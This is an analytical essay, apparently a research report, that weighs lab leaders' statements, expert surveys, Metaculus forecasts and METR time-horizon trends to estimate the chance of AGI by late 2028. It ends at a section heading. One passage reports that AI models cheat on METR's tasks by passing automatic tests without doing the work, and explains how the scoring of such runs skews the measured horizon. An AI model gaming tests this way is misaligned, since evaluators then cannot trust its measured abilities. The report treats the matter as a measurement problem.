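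Laboratory heads may also want to shape regulation. Hassabis's July essay, which Nairametrics identifies as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, combined its warning with a proposed standards body funded mostly by AI companies. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as partly a "positioning statement". A company that persuades governments to hurry may get rules that suit it, especially if few officials understand the technology well enough to write their own.

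Even if everyone were honest, selection would skew the forecasts of laboratory staff. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years, and that the laboratories hire half of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900. They would employ 50 people who expect AGI within five years and 45 who don't. More than half of their staff would then hold that view, compared with a tenth of the field, even if no one had learned anything from an unreleased model.

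The speakers also listen to one another, so ten similar statements from them may be worth little more than one. Business Today listed Altman and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, among the supporters of Hassabis's essay. Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is only as good as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. For ten speakers and an invented correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6 independent forecasts.

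### Is it just hype?

Some of the speakers ask for limits on their own products, which anyone who dismisses their statements as marketing has to explain. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei blamed the pace on competition with China and wanted the United States to stop selling chips to China. In September, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman said safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

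Altman went further on 30 November, when he called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause is unlikely to have been a publicity move, since it interrupted work on the company's main product.

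The reply has limits too. OpenAI was describing the downside of its own pause. Amodei told investors that the company that handles the risks properly will have society's "license to operate", so a reputation for caution can be good for business. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. He could answer that a company can't slow down alone, but then his call for a slowdown has required little sacrifice from Anthropic so far.

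Some people who warn about the dangers of AI have left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them, and he told Congress in September 2026 that "not much more than a year" was left. The safety researcher Alex Turner also resigned from Google, as thezvi describes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, but he left over military use of its models, which has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

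If the charge of hype means that the main speakers don't believe what they say, it is probably wrong. Amodei was worried about this technology long before he had shares to sell. But sincere forecasts can still be inaccurate, and selection and repetition would distort the views of even sincere people.

### Experts who expect a longer wait

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later left the company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hassabis listed the same gap in April 2026, along with weaknesses in memory and reasoning, but he disagrees with Karpathy about how long it will take to close. Karpathy spoke before most of the progress that led Hassabis to change his date, so Karpathy's estimate deserves less weight now than it did then.

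Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn too little about how the physical world works. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that such models don't reason reliably and that AGI will need other methods. These objections are to a method and don't imply a particular date, so AGI could still come early if laboratories find the missing method soon. Both men also have interests at stake, since LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative and Marcus's reputation rests partly on his criticism of language models.

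Hassabis also complained at Stanford that economists are sceptical because they don't see AI's effects in GDP. He thinks they fail to understand what is coming. He may be right, but economists are outside the small circle of AI leaders and look at different data, so their doubts are stronger evidence than another AI executive's would be.

### What testimony supports

The testimony alone is enough reason for governments not to rule out AGI by November 2028 in their planning. Several well-informed people sincerely think it might arrive by then, and at least one of them has kept to roughly the same dates since early 2025. A reasonable listener would still put the likely date somewhat later than the laboratory heads do, because nearly all the known biases make their estimates too early.

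The testimony is much weaker support for a window of three years. Most of the speakers predict what AI will be able to do, and only a few discuss when human decisions will stop mattering. Their dates also change too much to plan around. In May, Hassabis's earliest date for AGI was after Glenn's deadline, but by October it was about a month before the deadline.

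## What surveys and forecasting panels imply for the next three years

Only a few people head laboratories, and most of them have a financial stake in the answer. Surveys collect answers to the same question from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have much less at stake. But their results vary widely, and few report the chance that AGI arrives within three years, which is the number that matters most for Glenn's deadline. Readers usually have to work it out from a median forecast, the date by which forecasters think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

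### Who answered, and what they forecast

One research group has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest round, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 sets of answers. The results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" as 2042. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

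*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a second group, a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. They answer questions about AI every month, alongside superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The organisers asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

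The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century moves the experts' median year from 2050 to the late 2050s.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, expect much earlier dates. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900. In July the medians were August 2028 and October 2032. The general system has to be a single piece of software that passes several tests. One is a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio in which judges actively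 try to tell the machine from a person, according to Manifold's prediction-market copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

In the most recent and smallest survey, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.

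### From a median to a three-year chance

The simplest way to turn a median into a three-year chance is to assume that the event is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't yet happened. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every *m* years. After three years it is 2^(−3/*m*), so the chance of arrival within three years is

*p* = 1 − 2^(−3/*m*).

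For example, if the median is six years away, *p* is about 29%. The expert panel's date of 2050 is about 24 years after December 2026, so *p* is 8.3%. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that the event happens at all gives about 7%.

The constant yearly chance is only an assumption. Someone who thinks AGI needs a decade of further discoveries would put very little probability on the first few years, however close their median date. Published percentiles are better where they exist, so the table's figures for the two Metaculus questions are interpolated linearly between the published quartiles (the dates by which forecasters give a 25%, 50% and 75% chance). The other rows use the formula. One column ends at Glenn's original deadline, and the other ends three years after December 2026.

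| Who answered | Event | Median | Chance by end of November 2028 | Chance by 1 December 2029 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 8% | 12% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 | 2% | 3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if it happens | 4% | 7% | Forecasting Research Institute |
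| Superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if it happens | 5% | 8% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Website forecasters | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 64% | 75% | Metaculus |
| Website forecasters | First general AI system | November 2030 | 32% | 41% | Metaculus |

The Cybernews answers don't fit in the table because they are shares of respondents. Nearly 47% thought AGI already existed or would within two years, but that doesn't mean the group gave it a 47% chance. A researcher who ticks "three to five years" might still give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving next year.

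The published percentiles also show where the formula is inaccurate. It gives weakly general AI a 94% chance by December 2029, but the forecasters give only about 75%, because many of them allow for a long delay. For the first general AI system, the formula and the quartiles both give 41%. The formula's figure for the expert panel is probably too high. A constant yearly chance with a median of 2050 implies a 25% chance by about 2036, but the experts gave 2039 for that chance. Spreading their 25% evenly over the years to 2039 lowers the three-year figure from 7% to about 5%, and it should be lower still if they expect the yearly chance to rise over time.

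The AI researchers' survey fits the assumption better. In its 2023 round, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which is close to what a constant yearly chance would produce. To get these percentiles, the analysts fit a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gives, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement.

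### Why the answers are so far apart

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Weakly general AI is a much lower bar than a system that outperforms top professionals in every office job, which helps explain why its date is more than twenty years earlier. But definitions can't explain why the expert panel's date is later than the AI researchers'. The panel's definition of AGI doesn't require physical work and lets the system cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas high-level machine intelligence must do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. AGI as the panel defines it should therefore arrive first, but the panel's median date is eight years later, even though its members answered more than a year after the researchers and had seen more progress.

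The wording probably accounts for some of this. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first such system. A member who expects that system in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2040. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier report on the panel for a similar problem: it presented a forecast of how members would vote as the probability of rapid AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks everyone would recognise it, but also expects a fifth of the panel to call slower progress "rapid". She should predict that 28% of the panel will choose that label. The organisers corrected the report's wording.

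Wording matters even more in the AI researchers' survey. The researchers' median date for machines being able to do every task was 2042, but their median for the automation of every occupation was 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that in the previous round the organisers put the two questions to different people, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected society to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it largely unused for generations. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. The chance within three years is 12% on the task question and 3% on the occupation question, so neither figure deserves much trust by itself.

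The groups were also selected differently. Portfolio reports that the AI researchers probably include too few staff from the leading laboratories, because those laboratories now publish less in the venues from which the organisers drew their list. Laboratory testimony has roughly the opposite selection problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than laboratory staff were. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to forecast it.

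People within a single group also disagree, which a median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, reports that in the panel's 2025 answers, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

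Finally, some of the answers are old. The AI researchers replied in December 2024, and their median date had become five years earlier over the previous fourteen months. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would now be around 2033, and the three-year chance would be about 26% instead of 12%. There is no particular reason to think it did, but the next round could easily produce a very different number.

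### How these forecasters have done

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI itself. It also cites a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. AI researchers' estimates don't follow this pattern overall, having fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The expert panel's estimate of 24 years and the superforecasters' 21 are within the 15-to-25-year range, but a single set of answers can't show whether their predicted dates move back as time passes.

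Forecasts of smaller steps are easier to check, and experts have often been too cautious in making them. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The result is less dramatic given the size of the test. A reader noted below the article that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and other models had together already solved three.

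Most of the other results point the same way. Earlier work by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete reliably by the end of the year, and a new model came close to their figure before the survey closed.

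The main counterexample is a forecasting survey about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's participants as a group were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. People who volunteer for such surveys probably follow AI more closely than most economists do.

It is less clear how far to correct the panel's AGI date. An expert can underestimate AI progress on benchmarks and still be right that benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether an AI can run a hospital's accounts. If the panel's 24 years should be 12, the chance of AGI within three years is about 13%. If AGI is coming three times as fast as the experts think, the chance is about 18%. Even a correction that large leaves the chance well below one half for AGI as the panel defines it.

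The Metaculus forecast has a different problem, which is instability. Its median date for the first general AI system moved about three years later while AI was improving quickly, then moved most of the way back. An older copy of the question page, from when it had 1,499 forecasters, shows a median of April 2030. On 30 October 2025, another Metaculus page gave June 2033 for the same question. The median was April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and fell to November 2030 by October.

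Forecasters may have been right to move their dates later despite rapid progress, if AI improved less quickly than they had expected. New participants may also have changed the median. But a median that moves this much is a poor basis for a deadline. Using July's medians, the three-year chances would have been about 70% for weakly general AI and 30% for the first general AI system, compared with 75% and 41% three months later.

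The older forecasts allow one direct comparison with Glenn's claim. A few days before the month of his slide, forecasters gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by 13 October 2028, almost exactly three years away. A year later, they put the chance of its arriving by the end of November 2028 at about 32%. They thought AGI by Glenn's deadline was plausible but not likely when he wrote the slide, and they now think it is slightly more plausible but still not likely.

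Governments could reasonably plan on a 10% to 40% chance that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work arrives by the end of 2029. The low end allows for the panel's caution about past progress, and the high end is close to the Metaculus figure. The chance is well above 50% for weaker systems that some people would already call AGI.

### What an arrival date leaves out

Portfolio states that the date AGI arrives determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. This treats AGI's arrival as the date the window closes, but none of the main survey questions is about when the window closes.

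The window could close before AI reaches the milestones in these forecasts. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results objected that AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or every job. The panel's definition has a similar gap because it counts only systems on sale at a reasonable price. It would exclude a very expensive system that a company used internally to speed up its own research.

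If the window closes when superintelligence arrives, it could stay open for anywhere from months to a decade after weak AGI. On Metaculus, 357 forecasters give a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, with quartiles of about 8 months and almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the forecast date for weak AGI, gives January 2030. That date is only a rough guide, since adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. It is also ten months before the same site's median for the first general AI system, which makes little sense unless the people answering the two questions have different systems or different futures in mind.

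The Cybernews survey comes closer to showing when the window will close because it also asked about AI that recursively improves itself. Playtech reports that 26.2% of the researchers thought such AI already existed and 21.4% expected it within two years. Asked whether it could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. But people might still have time to deal with a major risk that arises within five years, so these answers don't show when the window will close either.

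Surveys also ask less often about how governments will respond. In the expert panel's ninth wave, the organisers did ask when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such a restriction could change when AGI arrives. The AI researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence assume that science continues undisrupted, so they can't show how much time a deliberate slowdown would add.

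## What extrapolating capability trends shows

Surveys record what people expect, and people can be wrong about how fast AI is improving. Another approach is to measure the improvement and calculate when AI would reach a given level at the same pace. Most such estimates start from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. The chart shows the length of the software tasks each new model can complete.

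### How METR measures a model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.

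METR then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, with tools for writing and running code. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 0.8, and it is always shorter.

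METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, since AI usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person. A model that solves a thousand one-hour problems also hasn't done a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could have done the same work in an hour.

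The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first five results come from METR (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks in January. The Claude Opus 4.6 result comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
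|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

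In March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had modestly raised some recent results, so the January figures for the newest models are probably a little high.

### How fast the horizon is doubling

The doubling time depends on which models METR includes. In January it calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview the horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years, which is eight doublings, or one roughly every four and a half months.

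In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She relied mostly on the long-run rate but allowed for some acceleration. By early March Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but her experience is a reason to doubt that the 196-day rate still applies.

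A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The group's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

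The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A doubling time of 89 days would need more than 20 points a year, which is faster than either Epoch AI or OpenAI has measured. This makes a doubling time of four months more believable than one of three, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR has also tested.

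### From sixteen hours to a working year

To turn a trend into a date, one needs a current horizon, a doubling time *d* and a target horizon. The wait is

*d* × log₂(target / current).

A common target is a working year of 2,000 hours (fifty forty-hour weeks). That is 125 times Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, or about seven doublings. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 9.3 doublings short of 2,000 hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours, which would bring forward the date of reaching 2,000 hours by only a month or two.

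| Starting point, March 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 16 hours | 20 months (November 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |
| 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes | 27 months (June 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) | 60 months (March 2031) |

Three of the six dates are before Glenn's deadline of November 2028 and three are after. Three years is therefore a reasonable reading of the trend, but so are two years and five. Like the survey forecasts, these dates are estimates of when a capability will arrive and don't show when the window closes.

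The date also depends heavily on the length of task chosen as the target. At 50% success and four months per doubling, AI would reach a working month (about 170 hours) around May 2027 and ten working years around August 2029. There is no strong reason to choose a working year as the target instead of a month or ten years. Most year-long projects consist of shorter pieces that a manager can hand out, so an AI that can reliably do a month's work might be able to take over most of a software company. But somebody also has to decide which projects are worth a year of work, and METR's original tasks don't test that.

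In this formula, an error in the doubling time matters more than a proportional error in the current horizon. If the current horizon is half what METR measured, the date moves later by one doubling time, or about four months. If the doubling time is twice as long as estimated, the wait doubles.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Metavert reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview spans about 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months if each doubling takes four months.

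Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. That would seriously undermine any exact estimate of how long a task AI can do today, but it matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for more uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the dates by about five months.

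The reanalysis couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and AI's progress on them would look slower than it was. Nobody can check this unless METR releases more data.

Another problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely rises from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. It was therefore much easier for AI to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the 89-day figure is based partly on progress through this easier range.

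Progress since then has still been fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes, and Opus 4.5's, nine months later, was 5.3 times as long, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. This compares only two models, but it gives some support to a doubling time near four months even on the harder stretch past 30 minutes.

Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily as tasks get longer than 16 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps always represent equal gains. If a 500-hour task needs some ability that a 50-hour task doesn't, the straight line on METR's chart could bend even if laboratories kept improving their models at the same rate.

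Models also complicate the measurement by cheating, which means passing the automatic test without doing the task. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and its reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves those runs out, and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which success crosses 50%, so whether those tasks are within the model's horizon could depend entirely on how METR scores cheating.

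### Clean tasks and messy jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear definition of success. Witkin points out that the tasks also rarely penalize mistakes and never involve working with or against other AI agents. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. In its own studies, AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

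In November, METR updated its time horizon chart with much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

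OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four success rates, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months. If that rate continued, it would reach a working year around November 2030, two years after Glenn's deadline.

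Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at 80% success. He estimates that AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with that reliability, whereas extrapolating from METR's tests gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The same rough curve also shows slow growth, with its 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. These two figures are shaky because they depend on tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit the curve.

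Some of the gap between tests and jobs comes from whose time is measured. METR's testers are new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project and might do the same work up to ten times faster. A task that METR would call ten hours long could therefore count as one hour at OpenAI. This can't explain all of a 33-fold gap, or why the gap would grow. A better explanation for slow growth may be that researchers gave their agents harder work as the models improved. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, and if the tasks became harder, the figures understate progress.

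AGI would also have to handle more than software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving cars and using a computer through its screens and menus, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, it will reach a horizon of one working year about 27 months later, assuming the same four-month doubling time. The delay may be longer if other fields are improving more slowly. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

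### A higher bar for reliability

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, extending the curve through those points gives a rough guess of about four minutes for its 99% horizon. For the 99% horizon to reach a working year would take almost fifteen doublings, or until about February 2031 at four months each.

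Not every job needs a 99% success rate. If someone can easily check the result, an AI that fails half the time can try again, but this helps only on tasks where its results vary. In METR's data on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate from about a half to at most two thirds. If the attempts were independent, four tries would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

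The right reliability level therefore depends on what one is worried about. A laboratory that uses AI to search for better training methods can tolerate many failures, since one success may make up for them all, so the 50% dates are relevant to how soon AI could speed up its own development. The 80% dates are more relevant to when AI could replace most human workers, though even they may be too early.

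These problems make the later dates in the table more likely than the earlier ones. By the end of 2028, AI could quite plausibly do software tasks that take a person a working year. For AI to do year-long tasks in almost any kind of office work by then, the trend would have to hold on messier tasks, in other fields and at higher reliability. The current evidence on each of these is worse than what the headline chart shows.

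### Can the trend last?

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and says it has seen no evidence of slowing. Its investigators also saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, whose newest models, some of them unreleased, have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

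Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, has also started to improve again. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, performed similarly, but GPT-6.2 did much better than GPT-5.2. This weakens the case that laboratories had exhausted the gains from pretraining. The evidence isn't conclusive, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the pattern is a measurement artefact.

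Past progress can't settle whether the trend will last, because growth that is about to level off looks exponential at first. The better question is what has been driving the trend and how much longer that can grow. The computing power used to train leading models has increased roughly fourfold a year. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years and about a thousandfold in five, and several things could get in the way:

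- Power. Chips are becoming more efficient, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. But if it doubled every year, a one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would need eight gigawatts after three years and 32 after five.
- Chips. Manufacturers can meet some of the demand by switching production from phones and other products to AI. Once AI takes most of the advanced capacity, supply can grow only as fast as companies build new factories, which takes years.
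- Money. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about $16 billion after three years, $98 billion after five and $9.5 trillion after ten.
- Data. Laboratories have already used much of the good text on the Internet. They can get round this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but that works best when a computer can check the answers.

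The cost of using AI is rising quickly too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring that to almost $800,000 a day for each researcher, so the rate can't continue.

These limits will probably have little effect before Glenn's deadline. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. If training runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach that size in late 2029. Money could run short sooner if investors lost confidence, since a laboratory that can't raise funds this year can't start building the data centre it needs in two years.

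Progress from reinforcement learning might also slow down earlier. Suppose a laboratory spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning. Increasing that spending tenfold raises the total bill by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the bill by 83%, and the one after that makes it more than five times as large. If much of the rapid progress since 2024 came from the cheap early increases, the doubling time could return to about seven months even while total spending kept growing. At that rate from March 2026, models would not reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a working year until late 2029 or early 2030.

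Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is among those who think limits on growth make the next few years unusually important. Computing power and the number of AI researchers can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2030. If today's growth is enough to produce AGI, it will probably do so by about then. Otherwise, progress will slow and AGI could take much longer.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that progress depends mainly on growing inputs. Naam cites some evidence for it from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that more spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But laboratories keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and AI that does research could speed that up. In that case, progress might continue after spending and power stopped growing. A slowdown could also be gradual,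 with no clear break around 2030.

If the argument is even roughly right, though, the chance of AGI in the next few years can be high even when the median forecast is late. Suppose AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in each of the next four years and a 4% chance in each year after that. The median date is the middle of 2035, but the chance of AGI within three years is 32%. With the same median, the constant yearly chance used to interpret the surveys would give only 22%. A government that planned for a nine-year window based on the 2035 median would overlook an almost one-in-three chance that AGI arrives in the first three years.

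## What has been observed inside the laboratories

Past trends are a poor guide to the next three years if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has, because most of the work happens inside a few companies that publish little. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, examine its internal data. The resulting study is the best evidence so far on how much AI contributes to AI research.

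### METR's study of Anthropic

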